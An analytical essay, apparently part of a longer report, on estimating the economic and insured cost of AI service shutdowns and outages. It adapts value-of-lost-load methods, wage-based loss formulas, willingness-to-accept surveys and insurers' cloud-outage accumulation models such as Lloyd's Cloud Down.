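| Case | What stopped | Length | Substitutes left | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 2026 | One new model, worldwide | 19 days | Opus 4.8 and all rival models | Merge rate 1.4 points lower without it; interval from 4.3 lower to 1.4 higher (Hua) |
| Mythos 5, 2026 | One specialised security model, worldwide | At least two weeks | Weaker models | Complaints, but no measurement |
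| Italian ban, 2023 | One chatbot in one country | About four weeks | Copilot, and ChatGPT through a VPN | No significant change in overall output (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) |
| ChatGPT outages | One service, worldwide | Usually minutes or hours | Other chatbots, ordinary search, waiting | Lower stock trading volume (Cheng, Lin and Zhao) |
| Federal phase-out, 2026 | One provider, for US agencies | Open-ended | All rival providers | No figure in Kahn's account |

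No government has switched off all frontier models at once, in one country or worldwide. The AI Kill Switch Act could lead to such a shutdown if several systems proved dangerous together, and this would remove the fallback that kept Hua's estimate small. No country has lost its older machine learning, such as fraud screening and demand forecasting, for longer than a brief outage either. The studies of coders and investors can't be used to estimate that loss, because a bank can't leave its customers without payments while it tries another model.

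The measured withdrawals lasted a month at most, which was too short for customers to leave or for firms to reorganise. They also came early, when Fable 5 had been available for three days and ChatGPT for four months, so almost everyone still remembered how to work without the product. A withdrawal from an organisation that had spent years reducing its staff around AI would test the claim that AI is becoming too costly to switch off. The insurer with no claims specialists left would fare worst, but so far it is only a hypothetical example.

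## Pricing each hour or month of lost service

The withdrawals of Fable 5 and ChatGPT let researchers measure lost work, such as a drop of 1.4 points in the merge rate, but not its cost in dollars. Estimating that cost requires a price for each hour or month that users go without AI. Electricity regulators need the same kind of price to decide how much to spend on preventing power cuts. Economists estimate it mainly from output, surveys or spending on backup, and all three methods can be adapted to AI with some care.

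### The value of lost load

The value of lost load is the loss from a power cut divided by the energy that customers would otherwise have used:

value of lost load = loss ÷ energy not supplied

If a power cut costs a factory $20,000 and deprives it of two megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity, the value of lost load is $10,000 per MWh. A planner can multiply that price by the MWh lost in another power cut to estimate its cost, then compare the result with the price of a new power line.

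The quickest way to estimate the value of lost load is to divide a region's annual output by the electricity it uses in a year. For example, a region that produces $2 trillion a year with 400 million MWh would have a value of lost load of $5,000 per MWh. This method needs only published statistics, but it assumes that production stops completely without power, that nobody catches up later and that nothing spoils. *Value of Lost Load Study for the ERCOT Region* (2024), which the consulting firm Brattle prepared for the Texas grid operator, warns that the method may underestimate the value for businesses in the short run and overestimate it in the long run.

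Brattle instead surveyed 2,991 households and 1,711 businesses. It asked households whether they would pay for protection against various power cuts, and asked businesses what each cut would cost them. The table gives the results per MWh for cuts that come without warning on a weekday afternoon. The last column, calculated from the others, is the total cost of cutting off one megawatt of demand for the full length of the cut.

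| Length of cut | Households | Small businesses | Larger businesses | All customers | Total cost per megawatt cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $3,964 | $666,907 | $22,721 | $35,685 | $35,685 |
| 2 hours | $3,303 | $407,229 | $12,783 | $21,326 | $42,652 |
| 4 hours | $2,039 | $253,454 | $8,064 | $13,340 | $53,360 |
| 8 hours | $1,407 | $195,591 | $6,507 | $10,435 | $83,480 |
| 16 hours | $1,091 | $239,280 | $9,463 | $13,581 | $217,296 |

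An eight-hour power cut costs a little over twice as much as a one-hour cut, probably because much of the damage happens at the start, when machines stop in the middle of a job. The following hours add fairly little for a while, but the second eight hours cost more than the first eight. Multiplying the cost of a one-hour cut by eight would therefore overstate the cost of an eight-hour cut more than threefold, while applying the average hourly cost of an eight-hour cut to a week-long one might understate the loss. Electricity North West's *Methodology for estimating the costs of long duration supply interruptions* (2025) notes that British values come from questions about relatively short cuts and so miss harms that appear only in long ones. Brattle also estimated values for one-day and three-day cuts, but advises against using them directly to plan for such events.

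Small businesses seem to value power about 170 times as highly as households do. Much of this gap comes from dividing the loss by a very small amount of electricity. A café that loses $1,000 of trade in an hour when it would have used 1.5 kilowatt-hours (kWh) has a value of lost load of about $667,000 per MWh, even though the loss is modest.

In Texas, advance warning lowered the values for every type of customer, presumably because people could finish a job or rearrange their day. Season and time of day made little difference. NERA's *Study on the Value of Lost Load (VoLL) in Great Britain* found that British customers care more about avoiding a cut in winter than in summer, but they use so much more electricity in winter that the value per MWh is lower. A planner who relied on the value per MWh would therefore protect people in the wrong season, and NERA questions whether economists should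 keep quoting values per MWh.

Official estimates can also change a lot for reasons that have little to do with customers' needs. The Australian Energy Regulator's *Values of customer reliability* (2024) used nearly the same method as its 2019 survey. Adjusted for inflation, the value for very large industrial customers fell from A$142 per kWh to A$12, while the value for very large service businesses rose from A$13 to A$33. The mix of firms in each group changed substantially between surveys, which explains at least part of the change in values. The ranking of industries also varies. Brattle's review of earlier studies found that service firms usually have the lowest values among businesses. In Denmark, the Danish Energy Agency's *Et dansk estimat for Value of Lost Load* (2025) found that they have the highest, at 294 kroner per kWh against 76 for small industrial firms.

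The third method uses what people spend to avoid losing power. Californian utilities have cut off power to millions of people for hours or days at a time to prevent wildfires. *The Value of Electricity Reliability* (Brown and Muehlenbachs, 2024) found that installations of solar panels with batteries rose in the areas with the longest cuts. Solar panels need a battery to keep a house running in a power cut, so the extra installations show how much the buyers value reliability. The resulting estimate is $4,980 per MWh, which puts households' total losses from these cuts at $406 million. The per-MWh estimate is close to Brattle's one-hour figure for Texan households but more than three times its eight-hour figure, which is the fairer comparison for such long cuts.

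### Choosing a unit for AI

To apply the same idea to AI, an analyst divides the net loss from a shutdown by the amount of service users did not receive. The unit of service could be a token, an hour of AI-assisted work or a month of access for one user.

Tokens are a poor unit for pricing lost service, even though providers can count them exactly, because the number a task uses changes quickly. Suppose a firm uses a billion tokens a day and would lose $10,000 from a day without them, or $10 per million tokens. A year later it runs agents that use 20 billion tokens a day, and it would lose $20,000, or $1 per million tokens. An analyst who multiplied the old price by the new volume would estimate a loss of $200,000, ten times too high. These figures are illustrative, but spending on Claude Code also grew far faster than output at the software company that He and colleagues studied.

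An AI-assisted work hour is a better unit for employees, because surveys already measure it and its value is easy to relate to wages. A user-month suits households, who use AI for many small tasks and often pay for it monthly, if at all. Neither unit works for a fraud model that screens card payments automatically, so the natural unit there is a screened payment.

Whatever the unit, a price for losing one provider with a day's notice can't be used for losing every provider without warning, just as the Texas price for one hour can't be used for sixteen hours.

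### Calculating lost output

For AI at work, the output method can start from the extra time that staff would need without it. The daily loss is

L = W × a × x × (1 − s).

Here *W* is the country's daily wage bill, *a* is the share of work hours in which people use AI, *x* is the extra time the same work would take without it, and *s* is the share of the resulting loss that users avoid through fallback or recapture. As an illustration, take a wage bill of $50 billion, 5% of hours AI-assisted, 25% extra time and 40% saved:

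$50 billion × 0.05 × 0.25 × 0.60 = $375 million a day.

If the average worker costs $40 an hour, the wage bill pays for 1.25 billion hours a day, of which 62.5 million are AI-assisted. The loss is then $6 for each assisted hour.

The 25% figure is already based on staff doing the work themselves when AI stops. To avoid counting that fallback twice, the 40% can include only the other ways to reduce the loss, such as switching to another model, using older software or postponing work until service returns. In the earlier identity, the gross loss is $2,500 million, human labour saves $1,875 million of it, and the other measures save a further $250 million.

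The formula also assumes that people work the extra time. If they go home at the usual hour, they finish only 80% of the AI-assisted work (1 ÷ 1.25), and the same calculation gives a loss of $300 million. But unfinished work is usually worth more than the wages paid for it, because its value also covers rent, equipment and profit. If wages make up 60% of the value of output, the loss is $500 million.

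Survey data now exist for two of the inputs. In the second quarter of 2026, US workers used generative AI in 6.3% of their work hours and saved 2.2% of all work hours by using it, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* Without AI, the work done in those assisted hours would therefore take about 35% longer (2.2 ÷ 6.3). With the same wage bill and the same 40% saved, these figures raise the loss to $660 million a day.

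The time savings come from a question that closely matches what a shutdown estimate needs. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, explains that workers who used generative AI for their job in the previous week say how many more hours they would have needed to complete the same work without it. The answers are guesses, though, and the highest option is "more than 4" hours, so someone who would have needed thirty extra hours chooses the same option as someone who would have needed five. Non-users count as saving nothing, even if a colleague's AI prepares half of what they work with.

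The next table changes one input at a time to show which matters most. The range for assisted hours comes from the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*, which estimated the share at between 1.3% and 5.4% in November 2024. The other ranges are illustrative.

| Input | Starting value | Range | Daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage bill | $50 billion | $45–55 billion | $338–413 million |
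| Share of hours AI-assisted | 5% | 1.3–5.4% | $98–405 million |
| Extra time without AI | 25% | 10–100% | $150–1,500 million |
| Saved by fallback or recapture | 40% | 80–10% | $125–563 million |

Doubling any of the first three inputs doubles the loss, so the least certain one matters most. Here that is the extra time work takes without AI, which changes the result tenfold. If the extra time is 100%, each AI-assisted hour takes two hours by hand, which costs an employer as much as losing the hour. A worker who has used AI every day for two years may have little idea how long the work would take without it, and could have become slower at doing it by hand. The one-day drills described earlier would give a better figure than any questionnaire.

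The fallback input can matter more in a narrow shutdown. If most people can switch to a rival provider, raising the share of value saved from 90% to 95% halves the loss, from 10% to 5%, and few surveys are precise enough to detect that difference.

An average can also obscure the most expensive work. Wages are a reasonable guide to the value of work that slows down, but a bad one for work that stops, because other business may depend on it. Suppose 5% of the assisted hours resemble the insurer's complicated claims, which nobody is left to handle by hand, and losing each of those hours delays $500 of business. These 3.1 million hours would cost about $1.6 billion a day before any recapture, more than four times the original estimate for all AI-assisted work.

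The calculation leaves out fully automated decisions because they take up nobody's working hours, so an analyst has to price them separately. For example, a bank might earn 50 cents from each card payment and expect an extra 20 cents of fraud per payment if it approved them all without screening. The bank would lose less by approving payments than by blocking them, so its own loss would be 20 cents per payment. If it blocked them, its customers would probably lose far more than the bank's 50 cents. These figures exclude knock-on losses at shops and suppliers, which the analyst has to trace with a different kind of model.

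Multiplying the daily loss of $375 million by 21 working days gives $7.9 billion for a month. The daily loss is unlikely to stay constant that long, because people and firms adapt while postponed work gets harder to catch up on.

### Asking people what they would accept

Much of what households get from AI has no wage or price, so economists have to ask people what it is worth to them. In March 2026, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues surveyed 2,000 US adults who had used generative AI (*What is Generative AI Worth?*, 2026). They asked each person whether they would give up all such tools for a month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a payment chosen at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500. Saying yes or no to a price is easier than coming up with one, and because each person got only one offer, the other prices couldn't influence their answer.

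One answer reveals little about one person, but 1,908 usable answers trace out a curve. The researchers fitted a logit model, which keeps the predicted share of people who accept between 0 and 1:

P(p) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β ln p))

*P(p)* is the share who would accept an offer of *p* dollars, and *α* and *β* are numbers chosen to fit the answers. The median willingness to accept is the price at which half would accept, e^(−α/β). The mean is the area under the curve of people who refuse:

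mean = ∫₀⁵⁰⁰ [1 − P(p)] dp

To see why the area equals the mean, suppose one user would accept $10 and another would accept $30. Both refuse offers below $10, and only the second, half the users, refuses offers from $10 up to $30. The area is $10 × 1 + $20 × 0.5 = $20, which is the average of $10 and $30.

The mean was $124.50 a month and the median about $11.40. The researchers multiplied the mean by 115 million users and twelve months to get a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year. Nguyen points out in *What is generative AI worth?* that people who give up a product also stop paying for it and should account for that saving when they answer, so subscription fees don't need to be subtracted again. From their July 2026 survey, the same researchers estimated a total of $183 billion, with slightly less value per user but more users.

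Multiplying by the median instead of the mean gives only about $16 billion a year. The gap comes from a minority of users who value AI very highly. For example, ten hypothetical users might need $1, $2, $4, $7, $10, $13, $58, $200, $450 and $500 to give up ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and all other AI services. Their median is $11.50 and their mean is $124.50, almost the same as in the survey, and the top three users account for 92% of the total. The mean is the right choice for a national total because that total is the sum of everyone's losses, while the median is a better guide to the typical user's loss.

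The mean is also much less certain than the median. The published mean and median together imply that *β* is about 0.41, and on that curve 29% of users would refuse $100. The value these users place on AI beyond the first $100 makes up more than two-thirds of the mean. A curve this flat has no finite mean unless the analyst caps the value a user can place on AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues set the cap at $500, their highest offer, and call this conservative. Extending the same curve to $1,000, with no new survey data, would raise the mean to about $200 a month and the total to about $280 billion a year.

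There is some evidence that the curve is already too high at the top. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that 12% of people refused even $500, whereas a curve with the published mean and median implies 17% to 18%. Fitting the same type of curve to the median and the 12% figure gives a mean of about $100, which would reduce the annual total to roughly $138 billion. The 12% figure is based only on the perhaps 270 people who got the highest offer, so its margin of error is about four percentage points. More offers of $500 and above would improve the estimate more than additional offers of $10.

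The paper also gives two values for the 2025 median, about $3.40 in the summary and main table and $2.27 elsewhere in the text. The difference doesn't affect the 2026 total, but it does affect growth in the median, which rose about fivefold from the lower value and a little over threefold from the higher one. Anyone who calculates that growth should say which value they used.

### How well the survey fits a shutdown

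Participants in the Stanford survey didn't have to give anything up and didn't receive the money on offer, and people don't always do what they say they would. An experiment with real payments would be more convincing. *PRISM-X* (2026) asked participants the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four AI assistants, then picked one assistant at random. Anyone who had bid at least the cost of providing it could buy the subscription at that cost, and nobody else got it.

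Bidders in this design do best by bidding exactly what the subscription is worth to them. If someone values it at £5 but bids £2, they miss a bargain when the price is £3. If they bid £8 and the price is £7, they pay £2 more than it is worth to them. Researchers could reverse the procedure for a shutdown study by asking people for the smallest payment they would accept to go a month without AI. Those whose stated minimum was no higher than a randomly drawn amount would receive that amount and have to give up AI for the month. Compliance would be difficult to check, since participants could use a chatbot on a friend's phone.

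People usually give higher figures when asked what payment they would accept to lose a service than when asked what they would pay to keep it. Energistyrelsen avoided asking what people would accept in Denmark, partly because earlier studies that did so had produced very high values. The agency suggests that people may think of reliable power as a right, and that someone naming a compensation payment doesn't have to consider their own budget. Brynjolfsson and colleagues defend asking what people would accept because people already have the tools being valued, so the relevant question is what it would take to part with them. That reasoning also fits a shutdown, in which people lose something they have. But some of the largest values may reflect annoyance at the idea of losing the service more than the harm the loss would cause.

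A more serious mismatch is that each person imagined giving up AI alone. A student might want $200 for a month without it, $50 for the lost help and $150 for falling behind classmates who still have it. If the whole class lost AI, nobody would fall behind, so adding up the students' answers would overstate the loss fourfold. In other cases, the sum would be too low. One person without a chatbot can ask a colleague who has one to look something up, or call a helpline that AI keeps free of queues, but neither option would work as well in a national shutdown. Researchers could measure the difference by offering half the respondents payment for giving up AI alone and asking the other half what they would need if everyone in the country lost it.

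The survey's monthly amount is also hard to convert to other periods. Dividing $124.50 by 30 gives $4.15 a day, but people can postpone most household tasks for a day, so one day without AI probably costs them less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the compensation for a year might exceed twelve times the monthly amount. That could happen if people can put off learning a language or sorting out their taxes for a month but not for a year. But they might also find other ways to do these things, which would reduce their losses in later months. The annual figure of $172 billion is the value of twelve separate months without AI, each starting with users who had it the day before.

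People also may not realise how much AI they use. The question named four chatbots, and few respondents would have thought of the summaries above their search results or the program that answers when they call an airline. The researchers acknowledge that this could make their figure too low. They interviewed only people who knew they had used generative AI, and multiplied the average by the number of users aged 18 to 64, so the total excludes teenagers and most pensioners. It also excludes what households would lose if older machine learning stopped and their spam filters and card payments failed.

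But the survey figure is much too high for the shutdown of a single provider. Respondents imagined losing every generative tool at once, but many used more than one, and users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude didn't place significantly different values on AI. The researchers suggest that these products may be close substitutes for the average user. If so, users would keep most of the $124.50 in value after losing any one of them.

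Nearly half the respondents used AI for their jobs, and those who did valued it more, so part of the $172 billion overlaps with the output calculation.

Firms could answer surveys like these too. Energistyrelsen asked Danish businesses and households about 16 versions of a power cut, which varied by duration (four lengths from two minutes to a full day), season (two) and notice (none or 24 hours). An AI version could replace the seasons with two scopes, one provider or all of them, and extend the longest duration to a month. Danish customers lose power for only about 20 minutes a year, so the agency warns that they find it hard to put a value on an interruption. AI users have more experience of interruptions, since ChatGPT's reported unavailability in the three months to September was 0.36%, about ninety times that of the Danish grid. They might therefore estimate the cost of a two-hour failure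 quite well, but they would be guessing about a month. The Australian results are a reason to survey the same large firms each time, since a few heavy users of AI could change the average substantially.

### Inferring value from spending on backup

Firms' spending on backup can be used to estimate the value of lost service without relying on hypothetical answers. If a firm pays *C* a year for a backup that it expects to provide *U* hours of service when the main provider fails, and reliability is its only reason for buying, it must value each of those hours at *C*/*U* or more. A firm that considers the same offer and declines it values those hours at less than *C*/*U*.

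Suppose a firm works 2,000 hours a year and its main provider is unavailable 0.6% of the time, the rate that Anthropic's published figures implied for Claude's website in early September. The firm can expect to lose 12 hours a year. If it pays $60,000 a year for a second provider solely to cover those hours, avoiding each lost hour must be worth at least $5,000 to the firm. If 200 of its staff depend on AI, that is at least $25 per person per hour.

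Contracts with second providers and for reserved capacity are mostly private, so AI has no public record comparable to the one of solar and battery installations that Brown and Muehlenbachs used. Published totals are hard to interpret. Anthropic's $1.25 billion a month for computers in Memphis pays for capacity that it uses every day, and only a small part of it, if any, is insurance. Many firms pay for two models because one is better at code and the other is cheaper, and they get protection against outages at no extra cost. Assigning the whole cost of the second contract to reliability would greatly overstate what these firms would pay for that protection.

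Spending also depends on how much lost service a firm expects. Kimi K3, the open-weight model described earlier, needs at least 18 large chips. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, reserving them all year costs about $315,000. If the firm expects to use them for 12 hours, the purchase implies a value of at least $26,000 an hour. But if the firm also thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance each year of a shutdown lasting a working month (168 hours), its expected use rises to 20.4 hours, and the implied minimum falls to about $15,500 an hour. An outsider who sees only the $315,000 has to guess how many hours of use the firm expected.

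A firm that buys no backup may still lose a lot in an outage. Brattle notes that where power is very reliable, a generator can cost more than it would save. Similarly, a bank might buy no backup for a month-long AI shutdown that would lose it a lot of money, because it considers the event too unlikely. A shutdown of all frontier models would also stop the usual second provider, so spending on one is weak evidence of what that event would cost. Spending on the firm's own servers, or on keeping staff who can do the work without AI, would be better evidence.

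Researchers could repeat the Californian study using the outages of 3 September 2026, when three services failed but Google declared no outage of Gemini. With company card payments or software invoices, they could check whether firms that mainly used one of the failed services bought more backup in the following months than firms that mainly used Gemini. As with the batteries, the extra purchases would be easier to attribute to reliability than the total spent on second providers. The comparison would work best for firms that hardly used the backup they bought, since a second model that they began to use every day could have been worth buying anyway.

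## How insurers model the outage of a shared AI provider

A firm that decides against a backup can buy insurance that reimburses the income it loses when a supplier fails. To set a price, the insurer has to estimate what an outage would cost all its policyholders together, since one AI provider may serve thousands of them.

Insurance works best when policyholders' losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. It expects to pay $10 million a year, and if the losses are independent, it will pay $20 million or more in only about one year in 300. Now suppose the firms lose the money only when the AI provider they all use fails. The average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. Insurers use the term "accumulation" for this build-up of losses from a single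 event.

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, list six conditions that make a risk insurable, including independent losses and a ceiling on the largest possible loss. Both are harder to meet when many clients share an AI provider. They compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and judged that dependence on a few foundation models is the clearest new problem for insurers. They cite Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, who told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one client but could not readily price "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" across many. Visavadia (2026), in *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses*, reports that Aon repeated the warning in November.

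### From an outage to an insured loss

Failures on this scale are too rare for past claims to be much help, so insurers work through imagined ones:

1. Find out which policyholders depend on the provider.
2. Choose how long the outage lasts and how likely it is in a given year.
3. Convert the downtime into lost income for each firm.
4. Apply the terms of each firm's policy.
5. Add up the payments.

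Three kinds of policy terms matter most. Exclusions rule out some causes of loss altogether. The waiting period is the number of hours that must pass before cover begins, and the limit is the most the insurer will pay. If a policy covers the event, the payment is

payment = min[L, c × max(0, D − w)],

where *c* is the income the firm loses per hour, *D* is the length of the outage, *w* is the waiting period and *L* is the limit. The table applies this to four imaginary policyholders that all use the same AI provider.

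| Policyholder (illustrative) | Lost income per hour | Waiting period | Limit | Payment, 10-hour outage | Payment, 24-hour outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freight broker | $50,000 | 8 hours | $500,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| Online retailer | $20,000 | 12 hours | $1,000,000 | $0 | $240,000 |
| Software company | $100,000 | 12 hours | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Law firm | $10,000 | Policy excludes failures at suppliers | None | $0 | $0 |
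| Total | $180,000 | | | $100,000 | $1,740,000 |

The firms lose $1.8 million in the 10-hour outage and $4.32 million, 2.4 times as much, in the 24-hour one. The insurer covers 6% of the loss in the shorter outage and 40% in the longer one, so its payments rise more than seventeenfold. The 10-hour result depends heavily on the waiting periods. If the three firms with cover all had 8-hour waiting periods, the insurer would pay $340,000, and with 12-hour periods it would pay nothing.

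An error of a few hours in the recorded length of an outage can therefore determine whether a policy pays out. When part of Amazon's cloud failed in October 2025, the disruption lasted up to 12 hours according to Actuarial Review, but 15 to 16 hours according to the modelling firm CyberCube, quoted in Risk & Insurance's *AWS Outage Loss Estimates Range from $38M to $581M*. A policy with a 12-hour waiting period would pay for three or four hours on CyberCube's figures and for none on Actuarial Review's. CyberCube estimated insured losses at $38 million to $581 million and thought the lower end more likely.

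To set a premium, an insurer weights these payments by how often it expects each outage. Suppose the 10-hour outage happens every two years on average and the 24-hour outage every twenty. The insurer can expect to pay $50,000 a year for the shorter outages and $87,000 for the longer ones, while the firms themselves can expect to lose $900,000 and $216,000. Short outages cause four-fifths of the firms' losses but little more than a third of the insurer's payments, so the insurer can reasonably give them little attention even though they cost its customers the most.

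### The Cloud Down study

*Cloud Down* (2018), by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the catastrophe modellers AIR Worldwide, is a useful template because it sets out nearly every assumption. It estimates what would happen to 12.4 million US businesses if one large cloud provider failed completely in all its regions, whatever the cause. The outage lasts half a day to a day in the mildest scenario, three to six days in the middle one, and five and a half to eleven days in the worst. No firm regains service during the first half of the maximum period, and service then returns gradually.

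To find out which firms used which cloud, AIR bought data gathered from outside the firms, such as their internet address records and the technologies named in their job adverts. Where it had no data, it assumed that firms used each cloud in proportion to that cloud's market share among businesses of similar size in the same industry. Market share alone can be a poor guide to a single insurer's portfolio. Dyn, an internet address service that failed in 2016, had about 4% of its market, but when AIR drew random portfolios of 100 firms, only about a fifth contained exactly four Dyn customers, and another fifth contained six or more. For one test portfolio, the estimated average loss from the three-to-six-day outage was $1.12 billion using market shares and $847 million using data on individual firms.

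AIR then calculated each firm's loss per day:

daily loss = daily turnover × share of turnover from e-business × gross profit ratio.

The gross profit ratio excludes costs that stop when production stops, such as raw materials, but not wages or rent. The model assumes manufacturers lose nothing for the first 12 hours because they hold stock. It also allows for backup plans, which half of smaller firms and 80% of those with turnover above $1 billion activate within a week. A working backup reduces the loss by 30% to 50%. Once service returns, firms take one to seven days to recover.

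*Cloud Down* illustrates this with a firm that loses $1 a day during an outage. After two days it starts a backup, which cuts the loss by 40%. Service returns five days into the outage, and the firm needs one more day to recover. It loses $2.00 before the backup starts, $1.80 over the next three days and $0.30 during recovery, or $4.10 in total. AIR repeated such calculations with 5,000 random draws of the uncertain quantities. The results below are for a failure of the largest provider, with 8-hour waiting periods.

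| Length of outage | Total loss | Payments if every firm had cover | Payments at actual levels of cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a day to 1 day | $5.89 billion | $4.83 billion | $1.08 billion |
| 3 to 6 days | $14.74 billion | $12.70 billion | $2.75 billion |
| 5.5 to 11 days | $23.80 billion | $19.91 billion | $4.23 billion |

In the middle case, insurers pay 19% of the loss. About $10 billion of the unpaid loss falls on firms without cyber insurance, and only about $2 billion is due to waiting periods and limits. Manufacturers suffer more than half the total loss, and the share of them assumed to have cyber insurance ranges from 1.9% of the smallest firms to 26.8% of the largest. Waiting periods matter more in short outages. Extending them from 8 to 24 hours reduces payments in the mildest case from $1.08 billion to $0.68 billion. Insurers still pay something because firms keep losing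 income after service returns. The four-firm example above leaves out this recovery time, so it may understate what insurers would pay.

The faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed Windows computers in July 2024 is a real example of the same gap between total and insured losses. Parametrix, which specialises in insuring against digital outages, estimated US losses at over $5 billion. Actuarial Review notes that insured losses were much lower because of policy terms and because many companies had no cover.

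*Cloud Down* gives no probability for any of its outages. It lists 74 cloud failures between 2009 and 2015, including twelve that lasted half a day or more, but most were limited to part of a provider's network. Only two reached all of a provider's regions, and both ended in under half a day. The three-to-six-day complete failure behind the headline figures therefore has no precedent in the data, and its likelihood is a matter of judgement.

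### Adapting the template to AI

An analyst could replace the cloud provider in this model with an AI provider, but would need a substitute for the e-business share, which measures how much a firm sells online. With the e-business share for manufacturers, 60.9% of shipments, a manufacturer with turnover of $1 million a day and an illustrative gross profit ratio of 40% would lose $243,600 a day. If losing AI stopped only 5% of its sales, also an illustrative figure, it would lose $20,000 a day. No survey of AI use described so far measures the share of sales that would stop.

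The e-business share also gives odd results for public services. Health care, utilities, public administration, agriculture and several other industries together account for about $32 million of the $14.74 billion loss, or 0.2%. Their share is this low because they sell little online, even though losing its computers for five days would noticeably disrupt a hospital.

The assumptions about backup would also need to change. When Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5, most of its users switched to an older model with little measurable loss, so a 40% saving from backup is probably far too low when one model is unavailable and its rivals keep running. It may be too high for an order that halts all frontier models, because users would lose their usual backup as well.

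AIR assumed that a firm that uses several clouds would lose more than an equal share of its income when one failed. With two clouds, it would lose more than half, because some tasks need both. The same could be true of a firm that uses one AI model to write code and another to check it. But if the firm can use either model for either job, it may lose almost nothing when one stops.

*Cloud Down* doesn't cover several providers failing together. In *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent*, Rosanes (2026) reports that researchers at the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen warn that AI losses can spread even among firms with different providers. An insurer that groups its policyholders only by the AI provider they contract with could therefore underestimate its exposure.

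### Later scenarios

Insurers have since published larger loss estimates for attacks by malicious software. In *Triple threat*, Georgiou (2024) worked with specialists from Beazley, Munich Re and Gallagher Re to model software that spreads through a widely used product, software that copies itself from firm to firm, and software that attacks a single industry. They applied these scenarios to 20,000 imaginary policies chosen to resemble the world market. Insured losses came to more than twice the market's premiums, or over $26 billion based on the $13 billion of premiums in their data. The assumptions are deliberately extreme, and the team could not attach a probability to them. The figure suggests how large a loss cyber insurers might have to survive, but it does not estimate the cost of losing an AI provider because the team left widespread accidental cloud outages for future work.

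*Microsoft's Email Outage Outlasted Common Waiting Periods* (Hinton, 2026) describes an outage stress test that the analytics firm Cyberwrite ran after Microsoft's Exchange Online email service failed for almost 24 hours from 12 November 2026. Cyberwrite scanned a random sample of 50,000 companies and found that 50.1% used the service. It then assumed that each of those companies lost all its income for 24 hours. The modelled loss was $7.4 billion to $8.5 billion, of which insurers would pay $740 million to $850 million.

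Cyberwrite presents the insured figure as an upper bound, since most companies can do business for a day without email. The exceptions include freight brokers who take same-day bookings and wholesalers who receive orders by email. Companies with revenue of at least $1 billion make up 4% of the affected companies but account for more than 70% of the modelled loss. An insurer could therefore improve the estimate considerably by asking a few hundred large clients what they use email for. The same approach would suit AI, because an insurer could send engineers to its largest clients but not easily to every small one.

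### Whether AI is a single point of failure

Modellers call a shared technology a single point of failure if its failure would interrupt many organisations at once. In 2025, specialists at the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter argued that AI had not yet become one, because too few organisations depended on it, and it affected too little of their revenue, for its failure to matter in a catastrophe model. They had consulted two leading modelling firms, CyberCube and Cyence. Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink* quotes Guy Carpenter's Rich McCauley, who said both firms saw AI mainly as a way to make existing cyberattacks more frequent and severe. His colleague Matthew Berninger acknowledged that there might be "some aggregation risk from ChatGPT going down", since firms that rely on an outside model can't work while it is unavailable.

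CyberCube took a different position in September 2026. In *AI Catastrophe Risk*, Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum set out the company's new framework, which sorts AI losses into six families. One covers failures in the AI supply chain, including the outage, withdrawal or revocation of a foundation model. They call such events "among the most systemic examples of AI risk" and cite the suspension of Fable 5 as the first time the US government directly forced the shutdown of a consumer AI model.

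This is a real change of view, but the framework includes no loss figure or new measurement of how much revenue depends on AI. Many more firms use AI than in 2025, which greatly weakens McCauley's argument for leaving it out of a model because of its limited reach. McCauley's other argument, about the effect on revenue, is less clearly affected because firms that lose one provider can often use another. The 2025 view could still be roughly right about a short outage at one provider but quite wrong about several providers failing together.

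Laux and colleagues explain why the revenue effect is hard to measure. An outside scan can show that a company uses Claude but can't easily show what for. An insurer would also want to know how widely the company has deployed AI, what the AI can connect to, and whether it assists staff or replaces them. Questionnaires help, but the answers go out of date quickly and are likely to be incomplete even when honest. Laux and colleagues expect that insurers will need to observe a company's AI use regularly from the inside, with its consent.

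We found no published dollar estimate of the losses from an AI provider's outage. Modelling firms may have private estimates, but outsiders cannot check the assumptions behind them, whereas they can check those in *Cloud Down*.

### What insurance policies cover

Even a perfect estimate of lost income would leave the insured loss uncertain, because many policies don't mention AI. Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organisation RAND examined incident databases, lawsuits and insurers' regulatory filings for a study published in September 2026. According to Hinton's *RAND Read The Filings* (2026), they found that some insurers exclude AI losses and some explicitly cover them, while the largest group does neither. They inferred the size of this group by elimination. They also name dependence on common models as one of five ways AI losses could accumulate.

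A silent policy may still pay, but the customer and the insurer are more likely to dispute the claim. If the software company in the table had a silent policy, the insurer would pay a total of either $1.74 million or $740,000 for the 24-hour outage, depending on how a court interpreted the wording. Insurers often share standard wording, so one ruling could settle thousands of claims the same way. A modeller who gives each silent policy an independent 50% chance of paying would get the average right but badly understate the worst case.

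In September 2026, the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM named an outage at a critical AI provider as one of four AI loss scenarios. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) reports that they did not specify which type of policy would pay for it. Cyber insurance is the obvious candidate, but Cyberwrite's chief executive, Nir Perry, points out that it pays for an accidental outage at a supplier only if the policy covers system failures as well as attacks, and either extends to technology suppliers in general or names the one that failed. The customer must also prove that it lost income after the waiting period ended.

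The suspension of Fable 5 lasted longer than all the waiting periods mentioned here, but a user who switched to another model the same day would have had little lost income to prove.

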